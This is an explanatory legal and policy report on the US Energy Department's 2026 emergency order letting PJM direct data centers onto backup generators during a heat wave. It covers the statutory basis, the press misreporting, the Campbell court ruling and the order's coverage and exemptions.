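# The US Energy Department's July 2026 order on backup power at data centers: terms and legal authority

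## What was ordered, when, and by whom

On June 30, 2026, during a heat wave in the eastern United States, Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed Order No. 202-26-33. This emergency order authorized PJM Interconnection, which operates the electric grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, to require data centers and other very large electricity users to run on their own backup power. PJM could do so only as a last resort, when the alternative was cutting off other customers. Wright extended the authority on July 3 in Order No. 202-26-33A, and the two documents (together, the "backup-power order") were in effect from the end of June 30 to the end of July 7. Both rest on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Secretary of Energy require the generation or delivery of electricity in an emergency.

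PJM spokesperson Jeffrey Shields said after the heat had passed that PJM never used the authority (Storrow, 2026, *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*). Much of the press coverage had instead given the impression that Washington had told data centers to leave the grid.

### Backup generators and the companies that run the grid

Data centers run computers around the clock, and some support services that cannot tolerate an outage. Luke and Harrison give medical records, bank accounts and airline reservations as examples. Owners therefore put generators on site, usually with batteries to supply power until the engines start. Most of the generators burn diesel, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, and they mostly stand idle except during tests and outages. The Department of Energy's press release announcing the order, *Energy Secretary Secures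 Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026), gives an estimate of more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation nationwide. It gives no separate figure for the PJM region, where total demand peaked at about 162 gigawatts on July 2.

The order makes more grid power available by reducing data centers' demand. If a data center that draws 100 megawatts from the grid switches to its own generators, those 100 megawatts become available to other customers, even though the generators send nothing to the grid. This is why Wright could include generators "whether synchronized or not to the bulk power system". A synchronized generator runs in step with the grid's alternating current and can feed power into it, while an unsynchronized one can supply only its own site, which is enough to reduce that site's demand. The order calls all of these sources, including on-site batteries, "backup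 generation resources".

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, designated PJM to run the high-voltage system that serves more than 67 million customers. PJM is neither a government agency nor a utility. It holds two certified roles that matter for the order. As Balancing Authority, it keeps generation and demand equal from moment to moment, and as Reliability Coordinator, it has the highest operating authority over the region's grid. Transmission owners, not PJM, own the high-voltage lines, and local utilities, called electric distribution companies, deliver the power to customers.

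PJM would therefore have to send any instruction to a data center through other companies. In a draft of its emergency manual, PJM (2026) makes transmission owners responsible for coordinating with distribution companies and retail suppliers so that large users can switch to on-site generation within 15 minutes. Wright's order lets PJM call on both kinds of company for help. The Energy Department found that an emergency existed and granted the authority, but left PJM to decide whether to use it.

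### Load shedding and the three alert levels

A grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand continuously. When the operator has no other way to meet demand, it can deliberately cut off some customers to keep the rest of the system running, which engineers call load shedding. The order's term for this is "firm load interruption", where firm load is the demand of customers who have not agreed to give up their supply. PJM (2026) labels its own control-room instruction a "Manual Load Dump Action". In demand response, by contrast, customers accept payment in advance for promising to use less electricity when PJM asks.

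The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory reliability standards, has a scale of three Energy Emergency Alerts for the approach to load shedding. Hanson (2026), in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, a review for the regional reliability body ReliabilityFirst, sets out the lower two:

- At level 1 the operator has committed, or expects to commit, all its available resources, and it is worried about keeping its required reserves.
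- At level 2 it can no longer provide the energy it expected to need. It has put its emergency plans into effect, short of cutting anyone off, and still holds a minimum reserve.
- At level 3 load shedding is imminent or under way. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026) describes it as the level at which rolling blackouts may occur.

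Under the NERC standard that Wright quoted, a Reliability Coordinator may declare whichever level it finds necessary, without declaring the lower levels first. Before a Balancing Authority requests level 3, however, it must have every available generating unit online and must have activated its demand-response agreements. PJM is both the Balancing Authority and the Reliability Coordinator.

The same standard already let grid operators ask the public for voluntary cuts. The backup-power order added compulsion late in the sequence, after PJM had called on the power plants and the paid demand response, and before or while it cut off households.

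### The documents in order

On June 27, Michael Bryson, PJM's senior vice president for operations, sent Wright a letter titled *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (Bryson, 2026). He presented it as a response to Wright, who had written to grid operators in January about using backup generators in emergencies. Bryson forecast peak loads of 159,563 megawatts on July 1 and about 162,860 on July 2, and wrote that the July 2 load might set a record. He also forecast temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit in the territories of BGE, Pepco and Dominion, the utilities around Baltimore, Washington and much of Virginia.

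Bryson asked for authority to direct backup generation at "large loads", which for this request included sites with a peak of at least 50 megawatts at a delivery point. He also wanted the order to make clear that PJM could have its transmission owners work with distribution companies to switch these sites to backup power, "including by disconnecting large loads from utility source powers". PJM would first use nearly every other tool it had. Wright granted the authority on June 30 for an initial three days.

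PJM came closest to directing large users onto backup generation on July 2. Generators broke down as demand rose, and Hanson puts the forced outages at 18,100 megawatts, compared with a seasonal norm of 12,800. PJM (2026) logged a level 2 alert from 5:00 that afternoon. At 5:32 it warned large users in its Mid-Atlantic and southern areas that it might have to direct them onto backup generation, and it kept the warning in place until 8:20. It issued a second warning on the evening of July 3, for the Dominion area only. Its July log contains no level 3 alert and no instruction to switch to backup generation.

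Accounts of the July 2 peak differ because they use different measures. Storrow's figure of 162 gigawatts, the second-highest in PJM's history, is the power customers drew. Hanson's preliminary figure of 168,158 megawatts, an all-time record, is for "unrestricted" load. The difference is about equal to the 6,113 megawatts that PJM credits to demand response that day.

On July 3 PJM's chief operating officer, Frederick S. Bresler III, asked for an extension through July 6. In *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33*, Bresler (2026) wrote that PJM had been close to triggering the backup-generator step the evening before, "if certain system contingencies were to have arisen". Wright signed the extension, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), the same day. The order omits Bresler's qualification and states that conditions had "nearly compelled" PJM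 to act. It granted the extension until July 7, without explaining the extra day.

Quotations from the order in this section come from the extension, No. 202-26-33A. Paragraph A of the first order, which Bresler's letter reproduces, has the same wording except for the starting date.

The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page for the backup-power order lists only two orders, dated June 30 and July 3. News reports dated July 2 and 3 can seem to describe another order to data centers, but no such order exists. Some of the later stories were late coverage of the June 30 order. Others confused it with the power-plant orders that Wright was issuing in the same days, which let listed plants run beyond their permit limits and do not concern customers' generators. He signed one for PJM on June 30 and extended it on July 2. He issued another to Duke Energy in the Carolinas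 on July 2, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page for that utility. The two kinds of order were easy to confuse even on the first day. *US Issues Emergency Order For PJM Interconnection As Heatwave Looms* (Anil, 2026), a Reuters story, cites a PJM request of June 29, which is the power-plant request.

| Date (2026) | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | PJM application | Backup generation at large loads |
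| June 29 | PJM application | Power plants |
| June 30 | Order No. 202-26-32 | Power plants in PJM |
| June 30 | Order No. 202-26-33 | Backup generation at large loads |
| July 2 | Order No. 202-26-32A | Power plants in PJM, extension |
| July 2 | Order No. 202-26-34 | Duke Energy power plants |
| July 3 | PJM extension request | Backup generation at large loads |
| July 3 | Order No. 202-26-33A | Backup generation at large loads, extension |

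### What paragraph A does

Paragraph A authorizes PJM, working with the transmission owners and distribution companies, "to direct backup generation resources" to run as a last resort before a level 3 alert and while such an alert is in force. After Wright signed the order, a data center in Ohio or New Jersey went on drawing power from the grid as before. It would have had to stop only if PJM had been about to shed load and had then given the instruction.

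The department kept this distinction in its June 30 press release, which says the power-plant order "directs" PJM to dispatch particular units, while the backup-power order "authorizes" PJM to act if necessary. The American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned utilities, used the same verbs in its summary.

Other passages in the order are worded less carefully and partly support the common description. Near the top, Wright wrote, "I direct PJM and backup generation resources defined below to comply". Under paragraph B, which is worded more strongly, the order "requires the operation of the backup generation resources described in paragraph A". Read alone, that sentence could be taken as ordering every standby generator in the region to start at once.

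Paragraph B more plausibly makes PJM's instruction binding once PJM has given it than requires every generator to run from the first minute. It refers back to paragraph A, under which generators run when PJM directs them to. Paragraph D confines their operation to the times PJM determines, and PJM would have had no times to determine if every generator already had to run. Paragraph F requires PJM to notify the department after it has directed any of them to run. On this reading, PJM could choose whether to direct the generators to run, and the order required data centers to comply if it did. "Authorized" describes PJM's position and should not suggest that the scheme was voluntary for the customers.

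Headlines and summaries left out most of these details. Semafor's *US heat wave strains grid* (2026) reported on July 2 that the department had "ordered data centers to use backup generators". TechRadar's *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* opened by saying that Wright "has ordered large data centers to switch from grid electricity", but said a few paragraphs later that the same data centers had received permission to disconnect. It then wrongly described the Duke Energy order as a similar measure.

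The description of the order as permission may have come from PJM's own publicity. In a June announcement that tED Magazine reprinted, PJM described an Energy Department order that would "allow" large users to turn on backup generation. That wording reflects the relief from pollution limits that PJM was also seeking but leaves out the compulsion.

BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (2026) says in its full headline that data centers "get priority", which wrongly suggests that the government had set emergency power aside for them. Under the order, data centers would have given up grid power so that other customers could keep theirs. In the trade press, The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) correctly describes the order as giving permission to PJM.

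In late July, PJM was still reporting that it had not required any data center to switch to backup generation, according to Hoplamazian (2026), in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*. At least one data center had run its generators anyway. On July 3, dark smoke rose over ACC9, a data center in Ashburn, Virginia. The company said it had turned the generators on under a PJM program for reducing load during peak demand, according to Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center as a heat wave*. This is consistent with PJM's log, which records that PJM called on demand-response customers across most of its territory, including the Dominion area, from early that afternoon.

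## The emergency power in section 202(c) and the finding that triggered it

Congress added section 202(c) to the Federal Power Act in 1935 and has not changed its main language since, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Federal Power Act* (2026). That language, now in paragraph (1), lists the situations in which the federal government may take charge of electricity supply and what it may order. Wright could give PJM authority over backup generators only if conditions in the first days of July 2026 qualified as one of those situations.

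### The text of paragraph (1)

The power exists in wartime, which Wright did not invoke, and whenever the responsible official "determines that an emergency exists by reason of" one of these causes:

- "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy"
- a shortage of electric energy
- a shortage of facilities for generating or transmitting it
- a shortage of fuel or water for power plants
- "other causes"

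The statute joins the listed causes with "or", so any one is enough. "Sudden" describes only the increase in demand, so a shortage that builds up slowly still counts as a listed cause. The situation must also amount to an "emergency", which the statute does not define. Courts usually read a catch-all at the end of a list, such as "other causes", as covering things similar to the items before it, even though the phrase alone looks unlimited.

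Once an emergency exists, the official may "require by order" temporary connections between facilities, and also the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". Interchange is the exchange of power between neighboring systems. Running a diesel generator is generation in the everyday sense, but whether Congress meant to cover a customer's own generator is a separate dispute. The official may act without a request, prior notice or a hearing, so the law did not require PJM's letter, but the letter is good evidence that the grid's operators expected trouble.

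The closing phrase calls for an order that, in the issuing official's judgment, will "best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". That gives the Secretary a wide choice of remedies, and Wright said little to justify his. In the extension order, the Department of Energy reasoned that backup generators could "prevent avoidable blackouts, thereby saving lives and reducing costs to the American people". Bryson had told Wright that PJM planned to use the generators before slightly lowering the supply voltage to trim demand, but Wright did not explain why the generators should come first or compare them with other measures. A court would probably excuse the omission, but "best" suggests that he should have weighed some alternative.

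Paragraphs (2) to (5) deal mainly with conflicts between an emergency order and environmental law.

### How the Secretary came to hold the power, and the 1981 definition

The statute still gives this power to "the Commission", meaning the Federal Power Commission, which Congress abolished in 1977 through the Department of Energy Organization Act. Section 301(b) of that act moved the old commission's functions to the Secretary of Energy, except for those that Congress assigned to the new Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The emergency power went to the Secretary, so Wright cited both statutes, and FERC, which regulates PJM's rates and markets, had no vote on the order.

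The department issued regulations for the power in 1981, at 10 CFR 205.370 to 205.379. Section 205.371 defines an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", which may result from a sudden increase in customer demand, or from breakdowns, weather and other events that the affected company could not reasonably prevent. A long shortage caused by poor planning can also qualify, but the company must then arrange a solution so that it does not need repeated emergency orders. The department explained at the time that a utility "must solve long-term problems itself", in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes.

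The word "unexpected" comes from the regulation, not the statute's list. It describes the inadequate supply, so the weather or the demand need not be a surprise. A utility can forecast a heat wave a week ahead and still face an unexpected shortage when several plants fail on the hottest afternoon.

### The evidence for each ground

Wright relied on every cause in the list except a shortage of fuel or water. His extension order restates much of PJM's June request, and most of the facts about the weather and the grid come from the two PJM letters.

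| Ground | Evidence from Wright or PJM | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden increase in demand | Forecast peaks of 159,563 MW on July 1 and 162,860 MW on July 2 | High demand, but close to the 2025 peak of more than 160,000 MW |
| Shortage of electric energy | "Tight reserves", and doubt about meeting the day-ahead reserve requirement | Thin reserves, with no estimate of a shortfall |
| Shortage of generation or transmission facilities | Recalled maintenance outages, possible limits on imports into the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia area, and a 3.8% reserve margin in extreme conditions | The strongest ground, and the one that best fits the extension |
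| Other causes | None identified separately | Little or none |

Bryson wrote that PJM expected load on both July 1 and July 2 to exceed the previous year's peaks. His July 1 figure of 159,563 MW is slightly below the 2025 peak of "more than 160 GW" that Wright took from NERC's 2026 summer assessment. The two figures may measure load differently, as the conflicting totals for July 2 do. PJM was preparing for demand that it had met a year before, or demand about 2% higher.

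Plant owners usually take units out of service for repairs when they expect demand to be moderate. On June 25 PJM issued the maintenance recall, which told owners to end that work and have their units available to supply power from just after midnight on June 29. Bryson said reserves still looked tight after the recall. He also raised the possibility of a local shortage, in which the region as a whole has enough power but the lines cannot carry enough of it into the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia area.

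Wright took his reserve margins from the same NERC assessment. A reserve margin is the surplus of available supply over expected peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. NERC calculated the 26% and 3.8% margins from its own seasonal figures. At the 162,860 MW peak that PJM forecast for July 2, those margins would equal surpluses of about 42,300 MW and 6,200 MW.

NERC's lower figure allows for high demand, plant outages and derates, which are reductions in what a running plant can produce. Even in this scenario, supply slightly exceeds demand. But 3.8% leaves little room, because an operator also needs reserves in case a large plant or line fails without warning. On July 2, forced outages exceeded the seasonal norm by about 5,300 MW, close to the 6,200 MW. The percentages support a finding of serious risk, but they do not show that PJM expected to run out of power.

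The extension rests on thinner evidence and misstates a forecast. Bresler forecast a peak of 148,725 MW for Saturday, July 4, and 140,153 MW for Sunday. Wright's order quotes PJM as forecasting "approximately 140,000 MW" for Saturday. That is about 8,700 MW too low, which weakened Wright's case.

Even the correct figure is about 14,000 MW below the forecast for July 2, and falling demand does not fit "a sudden increase" well. Bresler argued mainly that generators and power lines were more likely to break down after several days of heat, which belongs under the shortage of facilities. Wright found that the emergency would last through July 7, although neither he nor Bresler gave a load forecast for July 6 or 7.

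### The executive orders and the AI action plan

Wright also cited several policy documents. In Executive Order 14156, of January 20, 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. Executive Order 14262, of April 8, 2025, concerns grid reliability. The administration's AI action plan, from July 2025, recommended using existing backup power sources to support the grid during peak demand.

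The executive orders and the action plan are background. A president cannot expand a statute by executive order, and Wright instead named sections 202(c) and 301(b) as the sources of his authority. He wrote that the executive orders "underscore the dire energy challenges facing the Nation". The action plan helps explain why the administration wanted this particular remedy.

Executive Order 14262 is the most closely connected to the July events. It includes a procedural instruction for the department to speed up its emergency orders when a grid operator forecasts that a temporary interruption of supply is necessary to prevent a complete grid failure. Bryson made a less definite forecast in PJM's letter, warning that PJM "may need to rely upon" the emergency authority. Much of the rest of the executive order concerns keeping power plants from closing.

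Wright also cited a July 2025 department report on the outlook for 2030. According to the Congressional Research Service, it projects that national demand will grow by 101 gigawatts, about half of it from data centers. If plants retire as their owners have announced, the hours of supply shortfall rise from 8.1 a year to 817. The department cautioned in the report that grid operators would not let new load endanger the system that much, and that the figure instead represents data-center growth that could not happen. None of this shows whether PJM would have enough power on July 2, 2026. By citing the report, Wright made it easier for a critic to argue that the real concern was long-term.

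### Whether the emergency was "unexpected"

Wright claimed more in his formal finding than the statute requires. He found "an abrupt, unexpected increase in demand for electric energy relative to prior forecasts", together with the shortages. He did not say which forecasts he meant. The closest his order comes is NERC's observation that PJM's 2025 peak exceeded the 159 gigawatts projected for extreme conditions that summer. That peak came a year earlier and was a reason to expect something similar in 2026.

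The dates also weaken Wright's case for an emergency. Bryson's letter of June 27 forecast the heat for June 29 to July 3, and PJM had ordered the maintenance recall two days earlier. PJM's stakeholders had approved procedures for using customers' backup generators on June 24. PJM did ask for the order, but Wright had invited the request by offering orders of this kind in January. The growth of data centers was known even earlier, and Wright's order quotes NERC's warning about it.

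A critic can also point out that the emergency recurred. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists new authority for PJM over backup generators on July 14, September 1, September 17 and October 12. Under the 1981 regulation, a company with a lasting shortage is supposed to fix it so that it does not need a continuing order.

Even so, there is a good case that this was an emergency. An event can be sudden even if it was predicted, and a hurricane's landfall is still an emergency when forecasters have seen it coming for days. Heat can raise demand by many thousands of megawatts within a few days, far faster than anyone can build a power plant, and PJM could not know in advance which plants would fail. At a court hearing in May over the Campbell coal plant in Michigan, the government's lawyer argued that the Secretary "is not required to wait for a blackout to happen",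 as Inside Climate News reported. That seems right, because the power includes ordering generation to prevent a shortage, and an order issued after a blackout began would be too late to serve much of that purpose.

Demand may also have exceeded the forecast. Hanson's preliminary figure for unrestricted load on July 2 is about 3% above Bryson's prediction, though Hanson and Bryson may not count load in the same way. The July 2 figure could not have supported the June 30 finding, and Wright cited no such comparison on July 3.

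The finding is more convincing if it rests on the shortage grounds rather than on an "unexpected increase in demand", because the shortage grounds do not require a sudden or surprising event. PJM had specific dates, a specific region and a credible fear that breakdowns would use up its reserves. The finding's main weakness is that neither Wright nor PJM estimated how large a shortfall might be or how likely it was.

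### The Campbell ruling

On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on the scope of the word "emergency" in section 202(c). The case concerned a retirement-delay order, which keeps a power plant available after its planned closing date. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, intended to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant on May 31, 2025. It had spent several years planning replacements, and the state's utility regulator and the regional grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), had approved the plan.

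On May 23, 2025, Wright ordered the plant to stay available. MISO does not appear to have requested the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental organizations challenged it in court.

The government argued that demand in the Midwest was growing while weather-dependent wind and solar power replaced plants that can run when needed. The challengers defined an emergency as "sudden, unexpected, imminent conditions requiring an immediate response", according to *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a Notice & Comment blog post written after the May 15 argument. They regarded the government's worry as a matter for long-range planning. Earthjustice's earlier *Request for Rehearing of Order No. 202-25-3* (2025) similarly argued that the power covers only specific, imminent and temporary events.

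In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the challengers. Judge Pillard, writing for the panel, read the text of section 202(c) as covering an identified risk of a substantial shortfall that needs immediate action.

Pillard then looked at the neighboring subsections. Section 202(a) helps states and utilities coordinate their supplies voluntarily. Section 202(b) allows federal compulsion, but only when a state or utility asks for it. Section 202(c) comes after both, and she concluded that Congress meant it as "essentially the last alternative among the three".

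Her third argument was about the division of power between the states and Washington. States have decided for almost a century which power plants should open and close, and the Federal Power Act preserves that role. If the Secretary could order any plant to keep running because the region might one day be short of power, he could override those decisions almost at will. The court wrote that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

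The court held that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply, and that the risk must call for "immediate action by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states". The Campbell order failed this test. According to the case summary in the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the court found that Wright had shown only "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall", without specifying how severe or likely it was, or when and where it would happen.

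The court vacated the order, which had expired a year earlier, and Wright has continued to issue similar ones. On the day of the ruling he renewed the order for the Centralia plant in Washington state, and later that month he renewed those for two plants in Indiana and one in Colorado. On November 13 he issued a new order for Campbell, effective through February 12, 2027. It was the plant's seventh, and the owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

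The department asked the court on October 26 to rehear the case, either before the same panel or all the active judges. It argued that the panel was wrong to require deference to the states, according to the Climate Litigation Database. West Virginia and 12 other states filed a supporting brief on November 3. They argued that the ruling limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. A timely petition for rehearing ordinarily keeps an appeals court's judgment from taking formal effect until the court resolves the petition.

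Two bills in Congress would narrow the power. One, H.R. 7977, would limit it to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months, so a heat wave forecast for the same week would qualify.

### Whether a heat-wave order meets the Campbell limit

The backup-power order is much closer than the Campbell order to what the court described as proper use of section 202(c). Pillard wrote that the government had historically used the section for short-term crises, such as "blackouts caused by war or extreme weather events." The remark does not settle the matter, since Campbell was not a weather case and the July order came before any blackout. But it would be odd for the same court to find that record-level demand in a heat wave falls entirely outside the statute.

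PJM also supplied most of the details missing in Campbell. It named the days, the expected peaks and the area under most strain. The danger was a few days away, too soon for any state to address by planning new power plants.

The harder part of the test is the need for action by "DOE in particular". The court regarded federal action as proper only when states, utilities and regional grid operators are "unable or unwilling to respond". PJM, a regional grid operator, had asked for help. But states have their own emergency powers and regulate the local companies that serve most data centers, and neither Bryson nor Wright explained why the states could not have acted. Wright wrote his order two months before the ruling and had no reason to address the question in those terms, but a court would still judge the order mainly by the reasons he gave.

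He could have given two good answers. An instruction to relieve PJM's grid has to take effect within minutes, and 13 states and the District of Columbia could hardly coordinate one that fast. PJM also wanted the generators to run despite federal pollution rules, which a state cannot lift by itself. Together, these points make a strong argument that the July order meets the limit.

Later orders may be harder to defend in court. The department can cite a separate forecast for each one, but a shortage that returns every few weeks begins to look like the planning problem that the court left to the states. The October 12 order ran from October 13 to 16, well outside the summer peak season. A court might reasonably ask why PJM still needed emergency help by then, and what anyone had done since July to avoid needing it.

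### Rehearing and court review

Under section 313 of the Federal Power Act (16 U.S.C. 825l), a party harmed by a section 202(c) order must ask the department for a rehearing, within 30 days, before it can go to court. If the department does not act on the request within another 30 days, the request counts as denied. The party then has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. The court accepts the department's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and generally will not hear an objection that the party left out of its rehearing request. The order stays in force throughout, unless the department or the court suspends it.

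The first Campbell order shows how long a legal challenge takes. Wright issued it on May 23, 2025, for 90 days. The challengers asked for rehearing in June, and the Department of Energy (2025) gave notice on July 28 that their requests had already been denied by operation of law. It answered their arguments on September 8, after the order had expired. The court ruled a year later, almost 16 months after the order began.

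The second order followed a similar course. Wright issued it on August 20, 2025, and it lapsed about two months before the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), which is dated January 21.

The backup-power order lasted seven days in all. The deadline for requesting a rehearing of the first order was July 30. If a data center had requested one on the morning of July 1, the department could have gone without responding until July 31, more than three weeks after the authority ended.

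Federal courts normally dismiss a case as moot once a ruling can no longer affect anything. They make an exception for disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review", where the government's action is too short to litigate and the same party can reasonably expect to face it again. Both sides in Campbell asked the court to apply this exception, according to Notice & Comment, and the court did decide the case. The backup-power order fits the exception at least as well, because seven days is far too short for a lawsuit and PJM had received the same kind of authority again by July 14.

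A challenger would also have to show a real injury, which would be harder with the July order than in Campbell. There, Consumers Energy had to keep a coal plant running and wanted electricity customers to repay the cost. PJM never used its authority under the July order, so no data center had to start a generator because of it, and no neighbors were exposed to the exhaust. A company might point to the cost of preparing, or to the threat of an instruction under the next order, but a court could find either too speculative. The question is more likely to reach a judge after a later emergency in which PJM gives the instruction and a data center has to obey it.

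## Which places and facilities were covered, and whether the law reaches them

The backup-power order applied to the whole PJM region. Wright specified which types of generators PJM could call on but did not list individual ones. He exempted some generators and set no minimum size, which left the owner of a mid-sized data center unsure whether PJM had any authority over its equipment. The law's reach over that equipment is also uncertain. The federal government has used section 202(c) mostly on utilities and power plants, and no court appears to have decided whether it extends to a generator that a customer owns and runs only for itself.

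### The PJM region

In a footnote to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), Wright defines the PJM region as the District of Columbia and all or part of Virginia, West Virginia, Maryland, Delaware, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee, North Carolina, Indiana, Michigan and Illinois. Coverage depended on which Balancing Authority was responsible for a site rather than on state borders. Chicago is in PJM, while most of the rest of Illinois is in MISO. Wright cited a NERC rule that every load and every generator has exactly one Balancing Authority.

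The region did not include New York, the six New England states, South Carolina, Georgia, Florida or most of North Carolina. PJM could have called on a data center in Newark but not on one across the Hudson in Manhattan.

Bryson's stated worry was the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones. He asked for authority that PJM could use in a purely local emergency, such as one declared only for the three. Those zones include northern Virginia's data centers, and the Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026) describes Virginia as having the largest concentration of data centers in the world. But Wright granted the authority for the entire PJM region, so it also covered a data center near Chicago, hundreds of miles from those zones.

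### Which generators, and at which sites

Under paragraph A, PJM could direct "backup generation resources", a term that Wright applied to equipment "whether auxiliary, standby, directly-connected, battery storage or other". A standby generator starts when the grid fails. Wright did not explain "auxiliary" or "directly-connected", but because the list ends with "or other", any on-site source that serves as backup seems to qualify. The more important limit is the word "backup", which in its ordinary sense excludes the on-site turbines that some data centers run every day as their main supply. Ordering those turbines to run would also achieve little, because they already supply power that the site would otherwise draw from the grid.

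Paragraph A of the July order does not mention data centers. In January, Wright had limited the same paragraph to generators at data centers and at "other large load industrial and commercial customer sites", as quoted in PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026). Without that limit, the July paragraph, read alone, would also cover generators at supermarkets and homes.

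That is probably a drafting mistake. Wright still described the sites in two earlier passages of the order, and his opening paragraph refers to resources "defined below". Those two passages are the closest thing to a definition, so the order is better read as covering data centers and other large commercial and industrial sites.

Wright could have avoided the problem by listing the facilities covered. The companion order for power plants, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-32 Regarding Specified Resources* (2026), applies to particular units. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department also posted lists of the generators it had identified for some of the backup-generator orders it issued last winter. But in June, Bryson asked for authority over backup generation at large loads that the department had identified or that was "otherwise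 available".

### The exemptions in paragraph C

Paragraph C exempts generators that serve "a critical reliability or backup need", including those at:

- defense and homeland security sites
- first responders' facilities and 911 call centers
- air traffic control facilities
- hospitals
- water treatment and wastewater plants
- natural gas pipelines and gathering facilities, which collect gas from wells
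- "other similar facilities"

A site that runs on its own generators has no other power if they fail, unless it can return to the grid in time. A hospital should not have to take that risk to relieve a shortage elsewhere. The gas facilities are probably on the list because many power plants depend on them for fuel.

The examples are clearer than the general test. Every backup generator serves a backup need, so a literal reading would exempt all of them and the order would have no effect. Wright presumably meant a *critical* backup need. Even under that reading, some data centers could plausibly claim the exemption. A building that hosts a hospital's patient records or a county's 911 software is neither a hospital nor a call center, but an outage there could do similar harm. The same building may also host video streaming and advertising systems, and Wright gave no rule for mixed use.

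He also did not say who decides, or how an owner should claim an exemption. In its January notice, PJM said the question requires "a fact-specific analysis" and told large customers to talk to the companies that supply their power. Customers can do that in the days before an emergency, but not in the 15 minutes that PJM allows for switching over.

The July order also departed from Wright's approach in January by exempting hospitals altogether. In his January letter to grid operators, the Department of Energy's *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies* (2026), he wrote that it would be inappropriate to make military installations and hospitals run their generators "early in an emergency". He expected the operators to rank sites in order of use, with hospitals among the last to be used.

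### The 50-megawatt threshold

Bryson's figure of 50 megawatts comes from a footnote to his June 27 request. Wright did not adopt it, and extension order No. 202-26-33A contains no megawatt threshold. Bryson defined large loads to "include, but not be limited to" data centers and other industrial and commercial sites with a combined peak of at least 50 megawatts. It is unclear whether the size condition applies to data centers too or only to the other sites. He explained that he was trying to give enough notice to customers who might be affected, and that PJM might change the threshold in later requests.

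The version of PJM's emergency manual that took effect on June 24 instead uses "large load" and "data center" interchangeably until NERC approves a definition of "large load". Taken literally, this makes even the smallest data center a large load and leaves factories out. PJM added the note after Duquesne Light, the Pittsburgh utility, commented on a draft that it was "unclear to us at this time" which loads to include. Duquesne also proposed a table showing the megawatts available from each transmission owner, but PJM declined because it expected the numbers to change with every event.

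The results for a 30-megawatt and a 60-megawatt site, each with working backup generators and no claim to an exemption, are as follows:

| Site | Bryson's request | PJM's manual | Wright's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW data center | Unclear | Covered | Probably covered |
| 60 MW data center | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 30 MW factory | Not among the sites listed | Apparently not covered | Unclear |
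| 60 MW factory | Covered | Apparently not covered | Probably covered |

The owner of the 30-megawatt data center has the hardest decision. It could argue that "large load" in the order should mean what PJM meant when it asked for the order. But Bryson's definition was expressly open-ended, and Wright wrote of data centers "including, but not limited to, hyperscaler facilities", the very large sites run by the likes of Amazon and Google. That phrase implies that smaller sites count, so a cautious owner would have prepared to comply.

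The 60-megawatt site might fall below Bryson's threshold if it takes 30 megawatts through each of two connections, because he measured load "at each delivery point". The threshold applies to the site's demand, not the size of its generators. If the site has only 40 megawatts of backup, PJM can ask those generators to carry 40 megawatts, but the order doesn't require the owner to cut the other 20 megawatts of demand.

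On June 18, FERC approved another 50-megawatt threshold for PJM, unrelated to emergencies. It limits how much load a customer can offset with on-site generation when PJM calculates transmission charges and excludes on-site backup power, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

### How much backup capacity there is

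The only official total is a national one. In January, the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026) announced that the department had "identified" more than 35 gigawatts of unused capacity. Wright's letter of the same day put it at "tens of gigawatts". Neither document explains how the department arrived at its number, breaks it down by state or separates data centers from other sites, so the total may include generators at hospitals and other places that paragraph C exempts.

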